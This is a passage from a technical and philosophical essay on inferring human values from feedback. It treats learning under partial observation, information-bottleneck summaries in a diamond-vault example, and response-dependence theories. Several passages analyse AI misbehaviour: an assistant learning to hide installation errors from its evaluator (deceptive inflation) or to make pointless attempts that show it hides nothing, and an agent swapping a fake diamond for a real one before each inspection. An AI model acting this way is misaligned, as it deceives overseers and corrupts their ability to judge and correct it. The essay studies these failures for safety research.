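In the first case, the assistant should try CUDA and log any errors, but it learns to hide them because the evaluator overestimates the return of that policy by 1.5, a failure called deceptive inflation. In the second case, she is suspicious enough that the assistant gains nothing by hiding errors. But she is equally suspicious of an assistant that sensibly stops after the drivers, because its log looks the same. So the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This failure, called overjustification, lowers the true return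 from 1 to −2.5. A more suspicious evaluator can therefore cause a different failure, although with $p_H = 0.9$ and the first case's success rate, she would have taught the assistant the best policy.

Another example isolates the effect of presentation. An assistant has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, an add-on worth 5. A quiet success leaves no trace in the log. With a "verbose" option, the assistant produces a long record of the installation, which the person finds mildly annoying. If the annoyance subtracts 0.1, the quiet success is worth 5 and the verbose one 4.9. After a quiet success, she sees no mention of NumPy. If she believes there is only a 10 percent chance that it is installed, she values the quiet success at 0.5, while she values the verbose one at 4.9. The outcomes are almost equally good, but she rates them far apart and in the wrong order.

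Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated person's choices in both examples. In the CUDA example, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the agents' behaviour matched the theory in all but four of the settings tested.

### What feedback leaves undetermined

These failures arise partly because the learning method treats the person as if she saw everything. Suppose instead that the designer knows exactly what she believes after each observation. Her choices still reveal only her estimates, and the designer has to work back from these to the true returns. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits her choices exactly when

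$$\tilde G = G + G' + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ satisfies two conditions. Its average under her beliefs must be zero for every observation, and it must be a (discounted) sum of rewards for individual states. They call the set of all such functions $G'$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, her feedback determines the return function up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

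In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Suppose the person who sees this log considers the two cases equally likely and values each at 10. Feedback of this kind determines only the average of the two values, however much of it she gives, so it fits equally well with a value of 0 for success without the command and 20 for success with it. An agent that adopted those values would use the command, even though the designer's model of the person's beliefs was exactly right.

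In the NumPy example, the designer can resolve the ambiguity. A quiet success and no attempt at all leave the same log, so the person's estimate again determines only an average of their values. But a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, and the other logs provide enough information about those rewards to work out the value of making no attempt. The value of the quiet success then follows from the average. The minimal statistic for the verdict still merges the two outcomes. The designer can recover their separate values only because she also knows the person's beliefs and how rewards add up, neither of which is part of the verdict.

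When Lang and colleagues gave the learning method the simulated person's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four test cases, while the standard method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, in a case where the theory predicts that some ambiguity remains. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

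### Beliefs about features

Specifying a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states would be impossible in a realistic world, and people don't have such detailed beliefs anyway. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe her beliefs in terms of *features*, the higher-level properties that matter to her. Let $\lambda_\omega(s)$ be the strength of feature $\omega$ in what really happens, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ the strength she believes it has when she observes $o$, and $R(\omega)$ how much she values it. The true return and her estimate are then

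$$G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\, R(\omega), \qquad G_{obs}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega).$$

The ambiguity vanishes if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believes in after some observation. Suppose the features are a diamond on display and a hacked camera. If she never suspects hacking, her feedback contains no information about how bad she would find it. If she also judges some cases in which the hacking is obvious, the designer can infer how bad she finds it and apply that value to cases where she would miss it. This works even if her beliefs are wrong, as long as the designer knows what they are. If she approves of a robot because she mistakenly thinks it has grasped a ball, the designer can attribute her approval to grasping.

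This requires the function $\lambda$, which determines how strongly each feature is present in any sequence of events. In utility translation, the events belong to the new world model and the features to the person's old one, so a designer who had $\lambda$ would already have the translation. Lang and Forré partly avoid this problem by allowing a substitute set of features. There must be a linear map from one set to the other that also fits the person's beliefs, but the designer doesn't need to know the map. The substitutes must also leave no ambiguity. Lang and Forré propose taking them from the internal variables of a large neural network, since other researchers have found linear maps from such variables to concepts that people can interpret. They describe the proposal as preliminary. The designer would still have to specify, in terms of the network's features, what the person believes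 about each observation.

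## Theory: predicting observations and human judgments together

Future observations include far more than anyone cares about, and human judgments miss things that people would care about if they knew of them. A designer might therefore require the summary to predict the pair $(O, J)$, where $O$ is the future observations and $J$ is a person's verdict on the outcome. Adding $J$ never merges states that $O$ separates, but it may separate more states, depending on what the person knows when she gives her verdict.

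### A viewer who sees only the camera image

Suppose she judges the vault from the camera image alone. Once the image is fixed, the true state makes no further difference to what she says:

$$P(J \mid O, x) = P(J \mid O).$$

The probability of an image and a verdict together is then

$$P(O, J \mid x) = P(O \mid x)\, P(J \mid O).$$

The second factor is the same for every state, so two states that give the same probabilities for the images also give the same probabilities for the pair. Conversely, if two states give the same probabilities for the pair, summing over the verdicts for each image shows that they give the same probabilities for the images. Including $J$ therefore doesn't change which states merge.

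In the vault, predicting the viewer's verdict as well as the image leaves the minimal statistic at three cells and 1.369 bits, and the fake's translated utility at 0.889. Asking her for reasons or polling a thousand viewers would not help, as long as they all see only the image. The human simulator is a case of this kind, since *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it as translating the observations correctly and then filling in the rest as a person would. So is any verdict that the agent will hear, because it is already one of the agent's observations.

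The result also covers approximate summaries. For any summary $T$ of the state, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(T; O, J) = I(T; O) + I(T; J \mid O),$$

where the last term is the information that $T$ adds about the verdict for someone who already has the image. Here that term is zero, because nothing about the state except the image affects the verdict. An information bottleneck with the pair as its target therefore gives every summary the same score as one with the image alone, whatever the value of $\beta$.

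The proof fails if the state influences the verdict in some other way, though that influence may have nothing to do with value. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) mentions a well-known study which found that judges give longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. If such verdicts were added to the target, the statistic would have to distinguish states by football results.

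### An inspector who opens the vault

The inspector tests the stone, so her report depends on something the camera cannot show. The agent sees only the camera image and never hears her report. When the statistic must predict both the image and her report, it keeps all five states separate, because each state gives a different combination of the two. Its entropy rises from 1.369 bits to 1.822 bits, the entropy of the full state, and every utility function on the five states translates exactly.

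The inspector's report alone did not preserve the utility function of the owner who would rather have an empty vault than a fake. Predicting the camera's observations as well as the report does preserve it, because the camera distinguishes an empty vault from a fake and the inspector distinguishes a fake from a genuine diamond.

If the summary is exact, she doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose she calls 60 percent of genuine diamonds genuine, but also 40 percent of fakes. The probabilities of her report still differ between the two kinds of stone, so the summary distinguishes them. An approximate summary could easily lose this distinction, because her report now adds about 0.010 bits of information about the state to what the image provides, compared with 0.453 bits when she is always right.

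Rare inspections have a similar effect. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few resource-intensive evaluations based on full observation with many less demanding ones based on partial observation. If the perfect inspector opens the vault on a random one percent of occasions, an exact summary still separates all five states. But a summary of the image alone contains about 99.7 percent of the available information about the target. A designer who asked for 99 percent would therefore accept it and lose the distinction between diamonds and fakes.

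Before relying on such judgments, the designer needs to know that the evaluators have extra evidence and that it bears on what matters. Alur and colleagues developed a statistical test for this. In the notation used here, $O$ is the recorded data, $J$ the expert's judgment and $Y$ the outcome of interest. If the expert adds nothing, then

$$P(Y \mid O, J) = P(Y \mid O).$$

To test whether an expert's judgments add information, researchers pair cases with nearly identical recorded data and randomly swap the judgments within each pair. They repeat this many times. If the real judgments fit the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert probably knows something that the data do not contain.

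Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score, calculated from nine inputs, was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that their decisions contained information missing from the score. An evaluator can therefore be worse than a formula at predicting outcomes and still make a distinction that the formula misses.

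*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers by checking whether their actions predict students' later results beyond what administrative records do. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers target their help expertly, because the help itself can change students' results.

Both versions require a record of true outcomes. A hospital can often find out later which patients should have been admitted. But if a fake diamond is good enough that nobody ever finds out, the designer has no outcomes to use in checking whether the inspector can detect it.

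### A summary with only two cells

Even the perfect inspector may not help if the summary is too small. For example, suppose the summary has only two cells. In the vault, the image and the report together identify the state, so the information the summary contains about the pair equals the summary's entropy, which depends only on how evenly the cells divide the probability.

If one cell contains the states with a visible stone and a red wall, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, and the summary contains

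$$-0.45\log_2 0.45 - 0.55\log_2 0.55 = 0.993 \text{ bits}.$$

If one cell contains the genuine diamonds, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, and it contains

$$-0.80\log_2 0.80 - 0.20\log_2 0.20 = 0.722 \text{ bits}.$$

The split by wall colour therefore beats the split by genuineness, although only the second preserves the utility function.

The summary with the best score is a stranger one, which puts the state with a genuine diamond and a red wall in the same cell as the empty vault. Each cell then has probability 0.50, so the summary contains one bit. Genuine diamonds account for 0.40 of the 0.50 probability in each cell, so both cells get a translated utility of 0.80, and the utility function no longer distinguishes between them.

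| States in one cell (the rest are in the other) | Bits about the image | Bits about the report | Bits about the pair | Translated utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, red wall; nothing | 0.774 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Genuine or fake, red wall | 0.993 | 0.031 | 0.993 | 0.889 and 0.727 |
| Genuine, red wall; fake, blue wall | 0.540 | 0.031 | 0.993 | 0.889 and 0.727 |
| Genuine, either wall | 0.269 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 1 and 0 |

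Armstrong's result on approximate summaries implies that an optimal summary ignores wall colour if the inspector's report is the only target. Adding the image to the target makes wall colour relevant by definition, and including it can leave less room in the summary for the fact the owner cares about.

### Giving judgments more weight

The designer can instead score the two targets separately. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, 2013) extends the information bottleneck to several targets. The designer draws a network of arrows showing which variables should predict which, and the score adds up the information along the arrows. With one arrow from the summary to the image and another from the summary to the report, the score is $I(T;O) + I(T;J)$. Adding an arrow from the image to the report changes the score to $I(T;O,J)$ plus a constant, so the summary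 is again scored on the joint target.

The separate score for the split by wall colour is $0.993 + 0.031 = 1.024$ from the rounded figures, and for the split by genuineness it is $0.269 + 0.722 = 0.991$. Wall colour still wins, but narrowly. Friedman and colleagues use a single $\beta$ for all the targets, so neither term counts for more than the other. Suppose the designer multiplies the second term by a weight $w$:

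$$I(T;O) + w\, I(T;J).$$

The report has an entropy of 0.722 bits. Knowing the wall-colour cell leaves 0.691 bits of uncertainty about the report, so this split provides 0.031 bits about it. Knowing the image leaves 0.453 bits, so the report and the image share 0.269 bits, which is what the split by genuineness provides about the image. Genuineness wins when

$$0.269 + 0.722\,w > 0.993 + 0.031\,w,$$

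$$w > \frac{0.993 - 0.269}{0.722 - 0.031} \approx 1.05.$$

Of the fifteen ways to divide five states between two cells, wall colour scores highest when $w$ is below this threshold, and genuineness scores highest when $w$ is above it. Assigning states to cells at random cannot do better, because for fixed state probabilities mutual information is convex in the assignment probabilities and so reaches its maximum at a deterministic assignment.

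Extra weight can make even the camera viewer's verdict useful. Suppose she only says whether she sees a diamond. Her verdict distinguishes no states that the image doesn't already distinguish, but it shows which part of the image matters to her. If $w$ exceeds about 1.39, the best two-cell summary records whether the vault looks empty and ignores the wall. The fake still gets the same utility as a genuine diamond, but the empty vault now gets its correct utility of 0. With a street camera, extra weight on people's verdicts could likewise make the summary record a passer-by's visible distress rather than the movement of leaves.

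The weight has to apply to the whole of $I(T;J)$. If it applies only to $I(T;J \mid O)$, the information about the report that the image doesn't already provide, no weight makes the split by genuineness the best. The third summary in the table puts genuine diamonds with a red wall in the same cell as fakes with a blue wall. Anyone who also has the image can work out from the cell whether a visible stone is genuine, so this summary adds 0.453 bits about the report, as much as the split by genuineness. It also contains more information about the image, so it always scores higher. But the translation uses only the cell, and each cell mixes genuine diamonds with fakes.

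Separate scoring also misses information about how the observation and the verdict are related. Suppose one of the linked coins is the observation and the other is the verdict. A summary that records the link would score zero for any $w$, even though it would help to predict the pair.

The designer also has to know roughly what weight to use. The threshold depends on how common each state is, which the agent's policy can change. If fakes have a total probability of only 0.001 and genuine diamonds 0.899, the inspector's report needs a weight of about 1.39 instead of 1.05 to overtake wall colour.

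A very large weight is not a safe default, because it favours distinctions that affect the verdict over others that people value. Suppose the summary can have three cells and the weight is large. Two cells separate genuine diamonds from everything else. The third is used to divide the genuine diamonds by the colour of the wall behind them, which raises the information about the image to 1.069 bits. Using it to separate fakes from the empty vault would give only 0.469 bits, so the summary again loses the owner's preference for an empty vault over a fake.

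One could also penalise information known to be irrelevant. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022) studies summaries that must preserve one variable while revealing little about another, such as a private attribute. It scores preservation and leakage separately and adds a term for the summary's complexity. Treating wall colour as the private attribute would penalise summaries that record it, but the designer would need to know beforehand that nobody cares about wall colour.

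### Judgments about cases described in full

A person can judge a case without observing it. The designer could describe the facts that the camera would miss, which are the ones that concern Christiano and colleagues. The statistic would then predict what the person would say if someone truthfully told her that a fake had replaced the diamond.

Let $d(x)$ be the description of state $x$ that she would receive. If the description mentions whether the stone is genuine and she answers accordingly, her hypothetical verdict separates the same states as the inspector's report. Together, her verdict and the image separate all five states. But she learns about the state only through $d(x)$, so the proof about the camera viewer applies again, with the description in place of the image. If the description only describes what the image shows, the statistic again carries only 1.369 bits. The designer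 therefore has to know in advance which facts could change her verdict, or include every fact in the description.

Including everything creates other difficulties. Lang and Forré name three that arise when a person evaluates complete courses of events. She may not have access to everything that happened. Even with access, she may be unable to recognise the features she cares about, such as whether a long mathematical proof is correct. And even if she recognises them, she may be unable to put a number on how much she values the result. A good description can remove the first two difficulties by stating that the proof is correct, but then someone else has to know that it is. Asking her which of two cases she prefers, instead of asking for a number, could lessen the third.

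Utility translation needs the same kind of description for the states of both models. If the new model consists of quantum fields, telling her that a fake has replaced the diamond requires knowing which configurations contain a diamond, which is already the translation. Lang and colleagues suggest that evaluators question an AI system about the things they cannot see, which raises the same problem. This might remove the need to specify what the evaluators believe, but someone would still have to translate the system's answers from its ontology into theirs.

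## Philosophical argument: whether anchoring values in judgments is circular

A property is *response-dependent* if whether something has it depends on how suitable people would respond to it in suitable conditions. The usual example is colour. On a response-dependent account, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal eyesight in good light. Some philosophers think value works in a similar way. If they are right, people's judgments help to settle which outcomes are good, so they are more than a convenient target for a statistic to predict. But if an outcome is good because people judge it good, it is unclear what they are judging.

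Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependence" in a symposium with Michael Smith and David Lewis, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*. The symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), concerns theories with this basic form:

$$x \text{ is good} \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{suitable people would respond to } x \text{ in way } R \text{ under conditions } C.$$

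The double arrow means "if and only if", so either side is true whenever the other is.

Smith wanted to reconcile three plausible claims: moral judgments express beliefs, people who make them usually have some motive to act on them, and motives involve desires. Believing something is different from wanting it, so it is puzzling that a moral belief should come with a desire. If $R$ is a kind of desire, the belief is about what people would want under suitable conditions, which makes its connection to desire less puzzling.

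Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, states the idea roughly as "values are what we are disposed to value". He lists what a full theory must specify: the attitude of valuing, the kinds of things people can value, the ideal conditions, who "we" are, and whether the two sides of the formula match by necessity. The theory can become circular in how it specifies the attitude or the conditions and, for an agent that changes its world model, also in how it specifies who "we" are.

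### When the response is a judgment that something is good

If $R$ is the judgment that $x$ is good, the word "good" appears on both sides of the formula. Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, examine the same problem for colour and first concede that some circles are harmless. Defining courage as a disposition to act courageously doesn't teach anyone the concept, but it does convey that courage is a disposition to behave in some way. Similarly, "Sam is the father of Sam's children" doesn't identify Sam to a stranger, but it is true and tells the stranger something about him. But "Sam is the father of Sam's father" would make Sam his own grandfather, which is impossible.

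They argue that response-dependent accounts of colour experience have this worse defect. If seeing a tomato as red means seeing it as disposed to look red, then to look red is to look disposed to look red, which is to look disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on. The same series exists for blue, and nothing at any step distinguishes the two, so the experience never represents the tomato as having one colour rather than the other. A defender could stop the series by insisting that "red" simply means red. But the word would then name a colour that isn't a disposition, and the tomato's disposition to look red would not show that it has that colour.

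A similar regress could occur among evaluators. Suppose a firm tells them to approve a roof repair exactly when the other evaluators would approve it. They would follow this instruction equally well by all approving only sound roofs or all approving only leaking ones.

Evaluators don't normally think about what other people would say. An owner judging her roof, for example, thinks about rain. The regress arises only if the right-hand side of the formula describes what an evaluator thinks when she makes her judgment. A philosopher could claim instead that people's responses determine which things are good, whatever people have in mind when they respond.

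Boghossian and Velleman have a separate objection to this kind of move in the case of colour. People may merely have a convention of calling things red when they look red in standard conditions. That convention could be reasonable even if, as Boghossian and Velleman believe, nothing really has the colours people see.

This conclusion is disappointing for a philosopher who wants to know what colour is, but a designer who wants to predict verdicts can accept its counterpart for value. For her statistic, she has to estimate the probability that a person would call an outcome good, which she can do without defining "good". The circularity therefore undermines the definition but not her procedure, provided the evaluators base their verdicts on something other than one another's verdicts.

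McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, accepts that a concept and its response may be impossible to separate. His example is humour. An inclination to laugh cannot be the response that makes something funny, because people also laugh from embarrassment. The right response is amusement, and perhaps amusement can only be described as finding something funny. Nausea, by contrast, can be described without mentioning any property of being nauseating.

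McDowell is replying to Simon Blackburn, who offers a choice between treating moral features as the parents of people's sentiments and treating them as the children. McDowell suggests that the two could be siblings, meaning that neither explains the other. On this *no-priority view*, for example, people learn to be amused while learning to find things funny. David Wiggins defends a similar position in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987).

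This does not make every response as good as any other. McDowell thinks people can have better and worse reasons for their responses, and that someone with a sense of humour can use it to work out what a more discriminating one would be like. *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and 'Des Cannibales'* quotes Wiggins's reply to the worry that values become arbitrary if "man is the measure". He argues that even if morality is a human invention, people cannot simply stipulate what to say about an action.

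Boghossian and Velleman answer in a footnote that their regress also affects McDowell's account of humour. Even if it does not, a no-priority view offers little help to an agent that lacks the concept of humour, because the agent could not identify amusement first and then look for its causes.

*McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* distinguishes two forms of the no-priority view. On one, a valuable thing *elicits* a certain response, and on the other it *merits* that response. A statistic that predicts people's verdicts preserves only what outcomes elicit. A convincing fake elicits approval without meriting it, so the second form more naturally describes what is wrong with the fake. But "merits" is an evaluative word, and counting verdicts can't measure merit.

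### Replacing judgment with desire

Lewis avoids the circle by choosing another response. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) reports his point that one can't explain valuing as believing something valuable without first explaining what that belief consists in. Lewis instead explains valuing something as desiring to desire it. An addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug desires it but doesn't value it. The right-hand side of the formula then contains no evaluative word, and facts about value reduce to facts about psychology.

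Boghossian and Velleman's discussion of pain shows why this works. Someone who pricks her finger perceives the pin as disposed to cause pain. She can recognise pain without having the concept of a painful pin, so defining a painful pin this way is not circular. They deny that colour experience has this structure, because people see colours as belonging to objects but feel pain in their own bodies. Desire is like pain in this respect, because a person can want something without thinking about its value.

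However, a statistic that predicts desires does not merge the same outcomes as one that predicts judgments. Kubala describes a man, Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time. During the 2008 European football championship, he starts to follow the matches in Munich, is disappointed when Germany loses, and thinks his disappointment is appropriate. He still says no when asked whether football is worthwhile. Kubala argues that Rafael values football without believing it is valuable. Kubala also accepts that people can believe something is valuable without valuing it.

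Suppose two futures differ only in whether Rafael gets to watch football, and he judges them equally good. A minimal statistic that predicts this judgment merges the two futures, while one that predicts his wishes keeps them apart, so the designer can't treat the two targets as equivalent.

Unlike Lewis, the philosopher Crispin Wright prefers judgments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because he considers responses such as nausea and amusement too crude to capture what people think about subjects like morality and politics. Anchoring values in desires avoids the circularity, but a record of which taxes people dislike may not be enough to distinguish an unjust tax from an inefficient one.

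### When suitable conditions are those in which people judge correctly

People make mistakes when they are tired, badly placed or misinformed, so the formula has to exclude some of their responses. The formula becomes uninformative about value in particular if this is done the easiest way, by defining suitable conditions as whatever conditions make people judge correctly. It is then true of any property people can judge, including the shape of a table.

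Wright therefore requires a substantive description of the conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his list for colour. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must look attentively, have normal eyesight, know which object is in question and have no doubt that all these conditions hold. She must also understand the colour concept. This isn't circular, because understanding what "red" means does not tell her whether this particular object is red. Anyone can check the list without already knowing whether the object is red.

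A substantive list still doesn't settle whether people's judgments *detect* a property or *determine* it. Wright illustrates the difference with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. Wright thinks that judgments under the best conditions determine colour but only detect shape, and he places moral values in neither group. One difficulty is that a reliable judge of fairness presumably has to be fair, and whether she is fair is itself a moral question, so we cannot check her qualifications without settling some of the questions she was supposed to judge.

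Whether verdicts detect value or determine it affects how one describes the vault. If the verdicts of someone watching the screen determined which outcomes are good, a fake that she approved of would be good, and a statistic that didn't distinguish it from a real diamond would lose no information about value. To call the fake a loss, a designer must hold either that verdicts detect value but can be wrong, or that only the verdicts of better-informed people determine it.

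In the second case she must say which information people need. "Everything relevant" brings the circle back, because it means everything relevant to how good the outcome is. "Whether the stone is genuine" is substantive, but it covers only a danger that she has already thought of. (Full-information theories try to avoid the choice by supplying all the facts.)

Checking something may also change it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a chameleon. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs light to judge its colour, but when she switches on the lamp, it turns green. Before that, it was red, although nobody would judge it red under good conditions. Wright moves the conditions to the front of the formula, so that if conditions are good, then $x$ is red if and only if the observer judges it to be red. This avoids the false result that the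 chameleon in the dark is not red, but the formula no longer implies anything about its colour there.

An agent could exploit the original formula by keeping a fake in the vault and swapping in a genuine diamond whenever the inspector is about to open the door. The inspector would always report a genuine diamond, so the formula would class the vault as containing one even while it contains the fake. With Wright's remedy, the formula doesn't apply to the closed vault, but the agent needs a utility for that state too. Asking people to judge a truthful description avoids both problems, because reading a description doesn't change what is in the vault.

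Circular conditions, unlike a repeated "good", are a problem for a procedure as well as for a definition. If a designer has to collect verdicts whenever people are right, she does not know when to collect them. She can instead test evaluators on cases with known answers, then rely on their verdicts under the conditions in which they do well. This isn't circular, but it may not work for cases whose answers nobody ever learns.

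### Whether goodness can explain approval

Johnston himself doubted that many ordinary concepts fit the basic formula. His *missing-explanation argument*, which *Response-Dependence Theories* summarises for colour, starts from the thought that a tomato looks red because it is red, which seems to be an ordinary causal explanation. But if being red is just a disposition to look red, looking red is how the disposition shows itself, not a separate effect. The explanation then resembles saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

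One can make the same argument about value. People often think they approve of something because it is good. If "good" means that suitable people would approve of it, their explanation amounts to little more than that they approve of it because they are people who would approve of it.

One reply is that such a statement can still be informative because it rules out other explanations. If an owner approved of a repair because it was good, she didn't approve because the builder bribed her. Citing the sleep-inducing power likewise rules out that the patient was merely tired. Johnston could answer that people mean more than this, since they think the goodness produced the approval.

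Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, agrees that Johnston's argument defeats the usual formulation and proposes a better one, modelled on functionalism in the philosophy of mind. Behaviourists identified pain with a disposition to wince and cry out, whereas functionalists identify it by its causal role, as the state that produces such behaviour. Goodness would likewise be the property that causes suitable people to approve, so it could explain their approval. Philip Pettit takes a related approach to colour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the concept of red refers to whichever property gives normal observers sensations of red in normal circumstances. He and Frank Jackson allow that observers may not converge on any such property.

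For utility translation, this version has an advantage over the simple disposition, because it uses people's responses to pick out a property that may have a description in other terms, and the new world model might supply that description. But approval has many causes. When someone watching the vault on a screen approves, one cause may be the diamond in the vault and another is the picture. The picture is there every time she approves of what she sees, including when the stone is a fake, so it fits the causal role better than the diamond. An inspector's approval would pick out the diamond instead, so the result still depends on which conditions the designer chooses.

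### When the agent must first find the people

A definition of "good" can avoid evaluative terms and still be unusable after a change of world model. One example is "An outcome is good if and only if people who knew what was in the vault would want it." People, knowledge and wanting are concepts of the old model, just as diamonds are. The agent has to locate them in the new model before it can compute the statistic, so it needs part of the translation before it can start translating.

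Philosophers of mind study a similar task called *radical interpretation*. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* describes it as the problem of reading another person's physical states and behaviour in one's own terms, without distorting them. The interpreter has to work out the person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, since each affects what the others can be.

Anchoring values in judgments is not fully circular if people's verdicts are easier to translate than the things they judge. Several microphones may record the same spoken verdict. If any one recording determines what the speaker said, the verdict meets Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition. A new model then also determines the verdict if it agrees with the old model about the recordings and explains how they are connected. The agent could locate verdicts first and use them to translate the rest. This works for verdicts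 that someone actually gives, but there are no recordings of what a person would have said about an outcome that never happened.

A designer could also define the judgment as a recorded signal, like the button press that delivers a reward. This removes the circularity because the agent then needs no concept of a person. But a signal that the agent receives is already one of its future observations, so it adds no distinctions to them.

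The inspector's verdict separated more states because it depended on evidence that never reached the agent's sensors. If the inspector writes the verdict in a notebook that the agent never sees, the advantage remains, but the agent must now locate the notebook and the ink in its new model.

### Looking for a translation that agrees with itself

The agent could search for the translation and the judgments together, instead of locating the judgments first. It would try out a translation, use it to identify people and interpret their verdicts, and check whether the translation is self-consistent, meaning that those verdicts agree with the values it assigns.

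Many equations with the unknown on both sides have a definite answer. The equation $x = x/2 + 1$ has only the solution 2, and one can find it by starting with any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, and so on towards 2. But $x = x^2$ has two solutions, 0 and 1, and $x = x + 1$ has none. Whether the circle in a self-consistent translation is harmless likewise depends on whether it has one solution, several, or none.

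De Blanc's method could not tell a sealed box with a diamond from an empty one if the two states had no effect on the sensors. Suppose someone has looked inside the box and has a true belief about its contents, and the agent's model represents this belief but not the words she would use for it. The agent has to decide which state of the box counts as "diamond" and which state of her mind counts as believing that there is a diamond. Two of the four possible combinations give her a false belief, so the agent rejects them. The correct combination remains, but so does the one that swaps both the contents and the belief, and under that translation the agent prefers an empty box. If she says "diamond" into a microphone, the recording rules out the swapped translation, which predicts the wrong word.

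A recorded word is not always enough to identify what the speaker is referring to. Suppose a woman watching the vault on a screen says "diamond", and the agent hears her. Its new model represents the stone, the picture and her words, but the agent doesn't know whether "diamond" refers to the stone or to the picture.

| What happens | Genuine diamond in the vault | Diamond on the screen | What she says | If "diamond" means the stone | If "diamond" means the picture |
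|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on display | yes | yes | "diamond" | right | right |
| Empty vault | no | no | "no diamond" | right | right |
| Convincing fake | no | yes | "diamond" | wrong | right |
| Fake, and someone tells her | no | yes | "no diamond" | right | wrong |

Both interpretations can be self-consistent. On the first, conditions are suitable when the picture shows what is really in the vault or someone has told her the truth, and she is right in all such cases. On the second, conditions are suitable when she judges by the screen alone, and she is again right in all such cases. The agent can dismiss the last case on the grounds that gossip distracted her from the screen. If having a diamond is worth 1, a fake is worth 0 on the first interpretation and 1 on the second.

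The agent can't reliably settle this by choosing the interpretation that makes her right most often. If it has records of twenty undetected fakes and five that someone told her about, the first interpretation makes her wrong twenty times and the second only five, so the agent would conclude that she cares about pictures.

The designer can exclude the second interpretation by stipulating that verdicts count when someone has told the evaluator about a swap. This stipulation is the kind of substantive condition Wright requires. It works here because the word "diamond" and the report of the swap are both on record and the designer knew about the swap.

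Asking the woman whether she wants the stone or the picture is of limited help. She will say that she wants the stone, but an interpreter could shift what all her words refer to one step along the chain from the vault to her eye. "Stone" would then refer to the picture on the screen, and "picture" to the pattern of light on her retina. Her remark that the picture depends on the stone would still be true, because the pattern on her retina depends on the screen. Her answer would mean that she wants the screen to show a diamond and would not be content with a pattern on her retina.

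Philosophers who study how thoughts get their meaning also have to rule out such misreadings. In *Reply to critics*, for instance, Williams discusses a "twisted" interpretation that gets a person's concepts wildly wrong.

The shifted interpretation fails once she talks about more than seeing. If she says that the stone weighs two grams, then under that interpretation she is claiming that a picture weighs two grams, which is false. Each such remark that a translation has to make true rules out some of the alternatives. For the same reason, a search that starts from many clear cases is more likely to end at the right solution, even if others exist. "The translation that agrees with people's judgments as it interprets them" fails as a definition if two translations fit it, but a procedure can still find the right one if it starts close enough to it.

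Some rival interpretations may fit every case people can supply. If a fake weighs the same as a diamond, scratches glass and passes every other test people know, "diamond" could mean either a genuine diamond or anything that passes those tests. Both interpretations make everything people have said about the stones in the vault true, but they assign different utilities to the fake.

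## Philosophical argument: actual or idealized judgments

People who can't tell a fake diamond from a real one may still want only the real one once someone tells them which is which. An *idealized judgment* is the judgment a person would make under improved conditions, such as fuller information or longer reflection. A designer who wants the summary to predict human judgments has to choose between the judgments people actually make and their idealized ones.

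### Four ways to idealize

Roderick Firth's *ideal observer* theory (1952) defines an act as having a moral property if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth leaves out moral facts because an observer who already knew them would make the definition circular. The philosopher Kawall calls Firth's theory perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an idea that others have found in David Hume and Adam Smith.

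Firth's observer is the same for everyone, but Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts from a particular person, A, and asks what is good for him. He imagines A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about his own body, mind, circumstances and history, who makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. A+ says what he would want A to want if he found himself in A's place. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest identified this way.

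Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because the idealization changes his interests. For instance, Lonnie-Plus has no use for further information, but he may well want Lonnie to seek some.

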